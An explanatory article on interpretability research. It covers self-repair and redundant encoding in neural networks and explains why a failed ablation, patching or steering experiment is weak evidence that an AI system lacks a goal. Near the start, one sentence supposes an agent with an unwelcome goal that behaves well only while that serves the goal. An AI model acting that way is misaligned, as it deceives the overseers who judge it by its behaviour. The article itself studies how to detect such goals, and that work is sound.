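# Self-repair and redundancy in neural networks: what failed interventions show about whether an AI system has goals

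## What is inferred when an intervention on a goal fails?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs suit some task. Nobody writes a goal into the weights by hand, but some trained networks act as though they had one. For example, an agent trained on mazes heads for the exit by whatever route is open, and a coding model keeps working on a program until the tests pass. Knowing whether anything inside such a system counts as a goal would help predict what the system will do in situations its developers never tried. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, investigate this by finding the part of the network that seems to hold the goal, changing it while the network runs, and watching what happens.

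If a system behaves exactly as before after an intervention on a supposed goal, that is weaker evidence than it seems that there was no goal to change. A network can compensate for damage to one part through changes in other parts, which researchers call self-repair. It can also hold the same information in several places at once (redundant encoding). In either case, an experimenter may intervene on the right part, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the goal is absent.

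Studying behaviour alone would avoid this problem but has others, which is why researchers are interested in looking inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that keeps missing a target may have the goal but lack the skill to reach it, and that an agent with an unwelcome goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

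### How information moves through a network

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

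Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between tokens: in "The Colosseum is in", a head working at the last word can copy across what earlier layers have already computed about the Colosseum. The heads of a layer run side by side and their outputs simply add up. Neurons work on one token at a time. Each produces a number that is large when a certain pattern is present in the stream, and adds a fixed vector in proportion to that number. For one layer and one token, then,

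new stream = old stream + *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ + *m*,

where *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the outputs of the heads and *m* is the combined output of the neurons. After the last layer, one matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the prediction. Apart from a rescaling step, that matrix acts on a plain sum, so each component makes its own separate contribution to the score of "Rome".

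Information stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it, so many later components can copy or transform it. Every later component also takes its input from the stream, so deleting one head changes the input of everything above it.

Agents that see pictures often use a different design, the convolutional network. Each of its layers holds a stack of grids called channels, and each channel is a coarse map of the picture. One channel might have high values wherever there is a wall. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers about halfway through, or 32,768 numbers in all. The agent had learned to reach cheese, and a few of those channels have high values where the cheese is. Heads, neurons, channels and whole layers are all components, which are parts of a network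 that an experimenter can change separately. The values that components produce during a run are their activations.

### Reading and changing activations

Probing reads a network's activations without altering them. For example, a researcher collects activations from one layer as the network processes cheerful and gloomy sentences, trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart, and tests it on new sentences. If the classifier succeeds, tone can be decoded from that layer, but the network may not use that information. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) stresses that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation. The probe may also have learned the task itself. To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to intervene on it.

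Ablation removes a component's contribution during a run. In a model completing "The Colosseum is in", for example, zero ablation replaces one head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a large sample of text, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another sentence. The choice matters because zero has no special meaning for most components, and an average can be just as unnatural. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, which the pair never reaches on any input. Resampling keeps each component within its normal range, but it adds information about something else as well as removing the original.

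*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with its saved value, and checks how far the model's scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The difference between the two prompts determines what the test can locate. If the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the test would locate where the model tracks the language rather than the landmark.

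Patching can test whether a value is necessary to maintain a behaviour, by replacing it in a working run with the value from a spoiled run. It can also test whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, by copying it from a working run into a spoiled one. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

Steering needs no second prompt at run time. The researcher finds a direction *u* in the residual stream that separates cheerful from gloomy text, then replaces the stream's value *x* at some layer with *x* − α*u*, where α sets how strong the change is. With a suitable α, the model writes gloomy text.

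### Goals as variables

An agent moves on a grid of squares, one of which is marked. Wherever it starts, it walks to the marked square, going round any walls in the way. A coarse description of this agent needs three variables: where the agent is, where the walls are, and which square it is trying to reach. Their values are enough to work out its next step. The third is a goal-level variable, which is a variable in a coarse description of a system whose value is meant to explain the system's actions. It describes the agent as a whole. If the description is also true of the agent's insides, some component or set of components must be in a state that gives the variable its value. That component or set is a realiser of the goal. The description doesn't specify how many realisers there are. One channel could realise the goal, or eleven channels, or a pattern across a thousand neurons.

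Some definitions of a goal don't specify an internal state for an experimenter to intervene on. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we can say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm whenever saying so helps to predict its behaviour, whatever the mechanism. If an agent still walks to the marked square after someone has edited its activations, its behaviour is, on this view, clear evidence of its goal. The negative inference needs a more substantial definition. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as an internal state that forms before the action, persists during it, and can be fulfilled by different means in different surroundings.

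Given such a state, one can try to retarget the agent by changing its internal values so that it pursues a different target with the same skills. If this worked on the grid, the agent would go to the bottom right corner, still going round the walls, although the mark had not moved. The term comes from *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), which proposes making an AI system safe by finding its internal search process and pointing that process at a target people endorse. Readers doubted that trained systems contain a search process so easily separated from its target. One gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb that are good only for winning. Those rules would be of no use if the program were asked to keep as many pawns as possible. A system may therefore have a goal in every sense that matters and still respond badly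 to a new one.

### The negative inference

Suppose that a researcher finds a channel C with high values at the marked square, moves the high values to the bottom right corner, and sees the agent walk to the marked square as usual. The step from there to "it has no such goal" looks short. Written out, it is this:

1. The system has goal G.
2. Component C carries G, and no other component does.
3. The intervention changed what C carries.
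4. Nothing else in the network made up the difference.
5. The measure of behaviour could register the change.
6. If 1 to 5 are all true, then behaviour changes.
7. Behaviour did not change.
8. Therefore the system does not have goal G.

The argument is invalid as it stands. Lines 6 and 7 show that at least one of the first five lines is false, but not which one. To reject line 1, the researcher needs separate grounds for accepting each of the other four. Pierre Duhem raised the same problem about physics, where a failed prediction counts against a theory only in combination with all the assumptions that went into the test. The researcher must also make line 2 conditional (if there is such a goal, C alone carries it), because a component cannot carry a goal that does not exist.

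Redundant encoding is an objection to line 2. Suppose that several other channels already marked the target square before anyone edited C. They still mark it after the edit, so the agent walks there without any part of the network responding to the edit.

Self-repair gives a reason to doubt line 4. C may have been the only carrier, and the edit may have worked as intended, but later components respond to the change in C's contribution by restoring some of what it supplied. For instance, they might recompute the target from the picture of the grid, which still shows the mark. The two cases look the same to someone watching the agent.

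The remaining assumptions can fail in ways that are harder to notice. An intervention can miss its target, contrary to line 3, if a steering push is too weak or if the two prompts in a patching experiment are alike in the respect that matters. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses those that determine that the answer should be a country. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that an inserted value may be incompatible with the rest of the run, and that a behaviour may depend on a pattern that extends beyond the single vector being tested.

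Line 5 fails in a corridor where the marked square and the new target both lie straight ahead. An agent with the new target takes the same next step as an agent with the old one, so an experimenter who records only that step cannot tell whether the target changed. The experiment's power, which is the probability that it detects a real effect, is therefore zero.

Even the conditional in line 6 is more reliable for some interventions than for others. If someone rewrote the target of Stockfish's search, its rules of thumb would still favour the moves that win, so its play might hardly change. In this respect, a failed attempt at retargeting is weaker evidence against a goal than a failed ablation, because ablation doesn't require the system's skills to serve a new goal.

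### Three conclusions from one result

When an intervention has no effect, researchers may draw any of three conclusions, and they often shift from one to another when describing the result.

The most modest inference is "This component is not needed", meaning that the behaviour survived the loss of C. A failed ablation supports this fairly directly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention supports claims about the effect of a specific edit on a given measure and set of prompts. The same restriction applies when the effect is zero, so a failed ablation supports only the claim that C was not needed on these grids, under this kind of ablation, with the rest of the network free to respond.

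"This component does not carry the goal" is a claim about what C does in the intact network, and it can be false even when intervening on C leaves the output unchanged. The mistake is easy to make. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that lets non-experts try activation patching, explains that if the patched output is unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". But the information may have been encoded both elsewhere and in the patched component, and an unchanged output does not rule this out. A beginner who learns the rule in that form will rule out components that did carry the information.

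"There is no goal" is a stronger claim still, because it covers every possible realiser and the experiment tested only one. Repeating the test on each component in turn would not be enough. If two channels each mark the target square and the agent needs only one of them, removing either one changes nothing, but after removing both the agent can no longer find the square. Sen Sharma and colleagues found something similar in a coding model. When they cut off 122 attention heads that carry its next sub-goal from the task description, the model still performed the sub-goal largely as before, but its performance fell sharply when they cut off a broader set of 250. A thorough search would therefore have to cover sets of components, and a layer with 128 channels has 2¹²⁸ − 1 of those, about 3 × 10³⁸. That is too many to test, so a researcher who wants to deny the goal needs some other reason to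 think that the tested set included every realiser.

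## How do networks make up for a removed component?

The negative inference assumes that nothing else in the network made up for the change. In a transformer, a researcher can check this by tracking what each component contributes to a token's score. Suppose one attention head itself adds 2.0 to the score of "Rome". This is the head's direct effect. The researcher removes the head and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Later components respond to the missing output and together add 1.7 more to "Rome" than before, so the score falls by only 0.3. That fall is the head's total effect, the change in the output once the later components have responded.

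Self-repair is the gap between the two. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compute it as

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect = −0.3 − (−2.0) = 1.7.

If nothing downstream responds, self-repair is zero. It can be negative if removing the head also disrupts later components, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. If the score had fallen by 2.5, for example, self-repair would have been −0.5. These effects occur within a single pass through the network, as it computes one token, so they differ from a model returning to its topic several sentences after someone has steered it away.

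### Spare heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair while trying to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model's margin is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

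Researchers traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" has already appeared, and others use that information to turn attention away from "John" at the end of the sentence. Three heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, although removing them ought to ruin the behaviour. They used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that contained three unrelated names. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the margin fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29.

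Wang and colleagues searched the damaged network for heads that write directly to the output and found new ones. They picked the eight strongest and called them backup name movers. A backup component matters little in the intact network and much more once another is removed. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

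Gong and colleagues measured the eight heads' combined direct effect on the margin, which is 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers are removed. To check that this growth preserves the behaviour, they removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin dropped by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response helps preserve the behaviour. But 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' effect had grown, so other components probably made up part of this second loss.

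The model may have more than eight backups. Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26-head circuit and the whole model behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. They mostly did, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two results differ by as much as 3.09, most of the original margin. The model probably has other, unidentified ways of finding the name. The study also intervened only on attention heads, not on neurons, which do much of the compensating in other models.

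### Beyond one sentence pattern

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer before and after resample-ablating one whole attention layer.

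"The Hydra Effect" reports that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since a removal deletes the layer's own contribution and may also break whatever depends on it. In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 began to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They conceded the comparison is loose, because sometimes only one head grows and on average the answer still loses some of its score.

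Later attention layers supplied only part of the compensation, by adding more to the score of the model's preferred answer. The rest came from late neuron layers, many of which lower that score in the intact model. When an attention layer that had promoted the answer was removed, they lowered it less. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit on the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response of later layers. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from neuron layers subtracting less, and very little from attention layers adding more.

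Self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout may have increased it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it, but they present this as conjecture. Their evidence for self-repair comes from one model answering one kind of question. Removing a whole attention layer is also a crude intervention because it removes every head, whatever each one does.

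Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models running on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training data, resample-ablated each head in turn, and compared the head's direct effect with the resulting change in the score of the actual next token. They did the same with other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, because most heads matter for only a few tokens.

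These models partly made up for the loss of many heads in their later layers. This self-repair varies widely from token to token, which the averages don't show. For the same head, it can be close to zero on one token and greater than the head's whole direct effect on another, in which case the model predicts better without the head. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Pythia-410M that had large direct effects, the change in the score bore no clear relation to the size of those effects. An experimenter who averages over many prompts could therefore see no effect from removing a head, even if its removal hurts some predictions and improves others.

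Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits can still work despite self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest. An important head will usually stand out even if self-repair hides half of its effect. This argument is weaker for borderline components, and it does not apply where self-repair hides the whole effect, which they say can happen on narrow sets of prompts.

### Rescaling

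Some self-repair occurs without any component responding. Just before a transformer computes its scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream vector by a number *S* proportional to its length. Many newer models use a variant called RMSNorm, which has the same effect here. A head that promotes the right answer usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the vector shorter, so *S* falls and the division magnifies everything that is left.

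Rushing and Nanda work out the simplest case, a head in the last layer with no other component after it:

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the right answer had a score of 12, the head contributed 1.0 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.24 and the second is −1.02, so the score falls by 0.78 instead of 1.0. The 2% rescaling restores 0.22, more than a fifth of the head's contribution, because it acts on the whole score and not just the head's share.

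This was tested on a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. Among the tokens where the head mattered most, *S* fell for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation, and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing the head sometimes shortened the vector so much that the score of the right answer rose.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" estimates that, across models, LayerNorm restores about 30% of a removed head's direct effect. The estimate is rough, as the paper acknowledges, because it covers only the 2% of tokens where each head is most active, and because the raw ratios varied so wildly that the paper caps each token's figure between 0 and 100%. The paper concedes that, with this capping, 30% could partly mean that LayerNorm restores more than the entire direct effect on 30% of tokens. Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a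 different quantity.

### Opposition that weakens

The late neuron layers in McGrath and colleagues' experiment illustrate a more specific mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to the score of a token, and a later neuron that depends on the head's output erases most of this by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

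They found that a handful of neurons often account for much of the repair. The last layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and when they removed an attention head just before it, the neuron that responded most made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neurons that responded most were typically lowering the right answer's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the removal. The neurons that responded most varied, and no single one was among the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many others also changed a little, in directions that largely cancelled, so a few neurons lowering the score less do not fully explain the repair, even within the last layer.

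Attention heads can oppose earlier components too. Wang and colleagues noticed two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name, and they speculated that these heads help the model hedge its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just occurred. The head detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war".

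Their evidence is unusually thorough. From the weights alone, they found that for 96% of the vocabulary, the head attends most strongly to the token the model is predicting. For 85% of tokens, the token's own score is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. When they then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 77% of its effect on ordinary text.

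Self-repair follows from what the head normally does. In the sentence about the store, the head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers promote it and it has already occurred. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the head suppresses it less and its score partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in all the heads downstream of the name movers and found that the two opposing heads accounted for 39% of the total. Most of the rest came from other heads, including the backups, which work by a different mechanism. Even a full account of one head in one small model doesn't show how common copy suppression is elsewhere.

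### Repeated refinement

Rushing and Nanda favour what they call the iterative inference hypothesis to explain how a backup head starts copying names. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Earlier heads write a signal that a name needs copying, and several later heads can respond to it. Normally the earliest of these copies the name and also writes a second signal that keeps the others inactive. If a researcher removes that head, the next capable head cannot detect the removal, but it still receives the signal to copy the name and does so.

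Some direct evidence supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. On general text, the backups sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed. Rushing and Nanda also added three times the output of one head in GPT-2 medium to the stream that head receives. Its direct effect dropped, as one would expect if the output includes a signal that the task is complete.

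Other observations count against the hypothesis as a general account. Heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue a repeated sequence did not seem to be self-repaired, though Rushing and Nanda describe this as anecdotal. Some tasks also need several components to work in a fixed order, which a network can't easily repeat at every depth.

Later work suggests that layers revise one another's output all the time, even when nobody interferes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, which means each layer was partly reversing the one before.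 Unrelated vectors of that size would almost never reach −0.1. The pattern was missing early in training and, in the model the paper followed most closely, appeared by about a fifth of the way through.

To test for cause and effect, they doubled one layer's contribution, and the next layer counteracted it more strongly. The next layer removed almost exactly what the previous one had added along some directions, but reinforced the addition along others. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate interpretations and the next, using more context, removes those that don't fit. At "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add both "thousand" and "million" as candidates. They did not test this interpretation. The correction was absent in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first saw self-repair, so it cannot explain every case of self-repair.

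### Is all of it released opposition?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is probably too messy to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In their view, the components that seem to compensate were opposing the removed component all along, and ablation only releases that opposition. Earlier experiments could not show this because they compared only two conditions, with the component and without it. A component that switches on when another fails can produce the same two measurements as one that always pushes back in proportion. Varying the strength of the intervention can distinguish the two.

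They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed in one detail, such as "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Paris". In each model they identified one or two neurons that carry between 53% and 57% of the verdict, which they call the core. They then set the core to a series of values and labelled each with a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value for the statement, at λ = −1 it has its value for the twin, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two and favours neither verdict.

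At every dose they measured how much a given later component contributed to the correct verdict, *E*, and fitted a straight line:

*E* = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components, mostly single neurons, plus some directions within heads and layers. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them. It was negative for 52, which they call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays. They chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions are weak evidence about networks in general.

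A neuron in layer 23 of Llama-3-8B shows the pattern. For true statements, its own contribution is −0.011 and γ is −0.032, so in the intact model it contributes −0.043, which makes the correct verdict slightly less likely. It contributes −0.011 when the core is neutral and +0.021 when the core is reversed. All three values fit the same linear function of the core's state, but someone who compared only the first and last would conclude that the neuron had begun compensating for the damage. The amounts are tiny in this model. In Gemma-2-9B, a similar neuron restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones when the core was reversed.

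The dose scale also helps to explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false twin, so its neutral value is 2. Zero ablation takes this neuron past neutral to λ = −2, far beyond its value for the false statement. Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but not in every case. For one of GPT-2 small's name movers, Ahmad and colleagues calculate that mean ablation gives a λ outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of sentence pairs. Experimenters who thought they were making the same removal every time were making interventions of very different strengths.

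The evidence for a gradual response is good. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two doses in between, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. It is less certain that the response is linear. A curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements about six times better by a standard measure of error, and most responses level off beyond λ = −1. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows a smooth response, but not specifically a linear one.

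A negative slope, γ, also does not show that a component opposed another in the intact network. Ablation does not alter a network's weights, so in some sense every later response to it is fixed in advance, including a backup's. A counterweight differs from a backup because it already opposes the other component before the ablation. For example, a neuron in layer 20 of the same Llama model has an own contribution of +0.006 and a γ of −0.004, so it contributes +0.002 to the correct verdict in the intact model and +0.006 when the core is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues count it among the counterweights, but it supports the verdict from the start, and its support triples when the core's signal disappears, which is how a backup behaves.

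The same problem affects their reading of GPT-2 small. They varied two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in the layers above. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. They infer that the backup heads were also compensating by reducing their opposition. McDougall and colleagues had already shown this for the copy-suppression head. It is harder to reconcile with Gong and colleagues' figures for the backups, whose joint contribution was positive before the removal and tripled afterward. However, the two groups used different interventions and measured different effects.

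Patrawala and colleagues report an effect that released opposition alone would not produce. When they deleted a layer's entire contribution, the next layer stopped opposing it. Some layers, mostly early ones, also added content in the same direction as what was missing. The researchers caution that such a large change puts the model in a state it never normally enters, and that this response may have a separate cause. Still, the likeliest conclusion is that released opposition accounts for a good part of self-repair, probably more than researchers thought in 2023, and that some components do take over for removed ones.

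### Two figures for rescaling

Ahmad and colleagues also state that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the response they audited. This figure and Rushing and Nanda's 30% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

The 30% and 4.5% figures can both be true of the same network because they measure different things. LayerNorm restores 30% of a removed head's direct effect by magnifying the whole remaining score, but magnification could produce at most 4.5% of the change in a single counterweight's contribution. Suppose a neuron contributes −0.50 in the intact model and +0.50 after the intervention. Magnifying −0.50 by 2% gives −0.51, a small change in the wrong direction, so magnification explains none of the neuron's response. Magnifying an overall score of 12 by the same 2% would still add 0.24 to the answer.

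The interventions differ as well. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with unrelated material, which tends to shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in a value from the opposite statement, or an exaggerated version of it, which can lengthen the stream. They checked three neurons in three models and state that their limit does not apply to ablations that delete something. Gong and colleagues provide a more useful check on the backups. They repeated their removals in GPT-2 small with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value, and the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their importance. So rescaling contributes to self-repair in general but does not explain why those heads become more important.

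### Why it matters which one it is

A backup and a counterweight can produce the same total effect. In both rows below, component C adds 2.0 to the score of an action, and a later component D responds when C is removed.

| What D is | Intact network | After removing C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 0 + 1.7 = 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Counterweight | 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.3 |

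McGrath and colleagues make the same point with two small equations in which removing a component leaves the output unchanged, so its total effect is exactly zero. In one equation, a later component cancels everything the earlier component writes, and in the other it supplies whatever the earlier component fails to write.

In both rows, C adds 2.0 but the ablation shows only 0.3, so an experimenter who relies on the ablation will badly underestimate what C does. The rows differ in what D does when C is removed. If D is a backup, it can do C's work, so the action keeps nearly all its support. Philosophers use the term preemption for cases like this, where one cause acts while another stands ready. A counterweight can't do C's work and stops acting once C is removed, so the pair contributes nothing.

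A researcher deletes the activations of channel C, which marks the target square for the agent, and the agent still walks there. If later components acted as backups, the network has another way to represent the target, and the failed ablation is evidence that something besides C carries the goal. If later components had been counteracting C and merely stopped when it was removed, the researcher has learned that C's net contribution was small, but not what guides the agent. Another channel may mark the square, or the agent may be following a rule that doesn't involve a target.

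Removing D, both alone and after C, can show whether it is a backup or a counterweight. If D is a backup, removing it alone doesn't change the score, but removing it after C lowers the score by 1.7. If D is a counterweight, removing it alone raises the score by 1.7, and removing it after C has no effect. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation uses such comparisons to search for backups.

We should not apply the rates of self-repair in these studies to goals. The experiments concern a name, a fact, the next word of a document or a one-word verdict, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether their law holds when a model writes at length. Most of the experiments also measure how far the network restores a component's direct effect on the output. A component that represents a target may have hardly any direct effect, because it supplies information to the later components that select an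 action. To make up for its removal, the network would have to restore that information. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the layer whose effect grew in their experiment replaced only the lost score or also the information that later layers would have used.

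## Can the same information be held in several places at once?

Unlike self-repair, redundant encoding exists before anyone intervenes, so a researcher can look for it in an intact network. For instance, the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied has eleven channels that mark the cheese's location. Redundant encoding and self-repair can both occur in the same experiment.

A single layer can hold the same information more than once, so a classifier may be able to read a fact from either half of the layer's vector. Information can also recur across layers, because later layers receive what earlier ones added to the residual stream. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a classifier that combines readings from many layers to judge whether a language model answered from memory or from a document in its prompt. Dropping any one layer's reading lowered the classifier's score by at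 most 0.006, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The layers therefore duplicate much of the information the classifier needs, though this test does not show what the model itself needs.

Later layers can also compute the information again from the input. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a clear case in Huginn, a small language model that runs the same four layers repeatedly and feeds the encoded prompt back in on each pass. Partway through a 16-pass run, they swapped the encoded prompt for one that differed by a word. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the swap came as late as pass 12. When they stopped feeding in the prompt at pass 8, the answer that had been readable inside the model disappeared almost at once. In such a model, the effect of an ablation wears off within about two passes because the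 model can compute the answer from the prompt again. Standard transformers don't feed the prompt back in, but their attention heads can return to earlier tokens, so later layers often have the information they need to repeat a computation.

A model that writes out its reasoning can also store information in its own text. If it writes "the exit is in the bottom right corner", it can reread those words at every later step, and editing the activations that first produced the sentence will no longer change it. Deleting the sentence may not be enough, because the model may write it again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and Rajamanoharan, 2025) measures how resilient a sentence of reasoning is by resampling the text repeatedly.

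### Removing a concept one direction at a time

Researchers who suspect that a layer holds a concept along several directions can try to remove all of them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure for this called iterative nullspace projection. It starts from a set of vectors with labels, such as "noun" and "verb", and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier has a direction *w*, which we can scale to length 1, and it decides by how far each vector *x* extends along *w*. The next step deletes that part of every vector:

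new *x* = *x* − (*x*·*w*)*w*.

The old classifier now gets a reading of zero from every vector. The researcher trains a new classifier on the edited vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried the procedure on GloVe word vectors, lists of numbers that each represent a single word. At first, a linear classifier separated male-leaning words from female-leaning ones perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance. But a small neural network, which can combine directions nonlinearly, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Transformer layers are nonlinear too, so a model might still use a concept after this kind of erasure.

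The number of rounds can exceed the number of copies. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed gender about as well with a single projection, along the line between the average vectors of the two groups. Repeated rounds overcount because a classifier's direction usually tilts away from that line to avoid noise. Suppose the two averages differ only along (1, 0), and the classifier settles on (0.8, 0.6). Deleting the classifier's direction leaves a difference of (0.36, −0.48), which is 60% as long as the original. The next round then finds a second direction, even though the averages originally differed along only one.

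A single projection can also remove two copies. If a layer marks nouns with +1 and verbs with −1 in each of two coordinates, the noun and verb averages lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and projecting out the diagonal between them erases both marks. The number of rounds therefore depends on the method and is a poor measure of how many copies there were.

*LEACE* (2023) proves why one projection can be enough. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. The LEACE erasure method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. The researchers tested it on BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a layer to erase 18 parts of speech. Iterative nullspace projection removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than guessing. If behaviour changes after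 360 dimensions are removed, it is hard to know whether the loss of the concept or of something else caused the change.

### One layer or every layer

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative nullspace projection to test which grammatical information BERT relies on. They erased parts of speech from its last layer and measured how often it still guessed a hidden word correctly. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, while erasing the same number of random directions only lowered it to 54.6%. The random comparison is essential because deleting enough directions of any kind can lower accuracy. When they erased the grammatical relations between words, accuracy fell to 4.7%, but erasing as many random directions did just as much damage.

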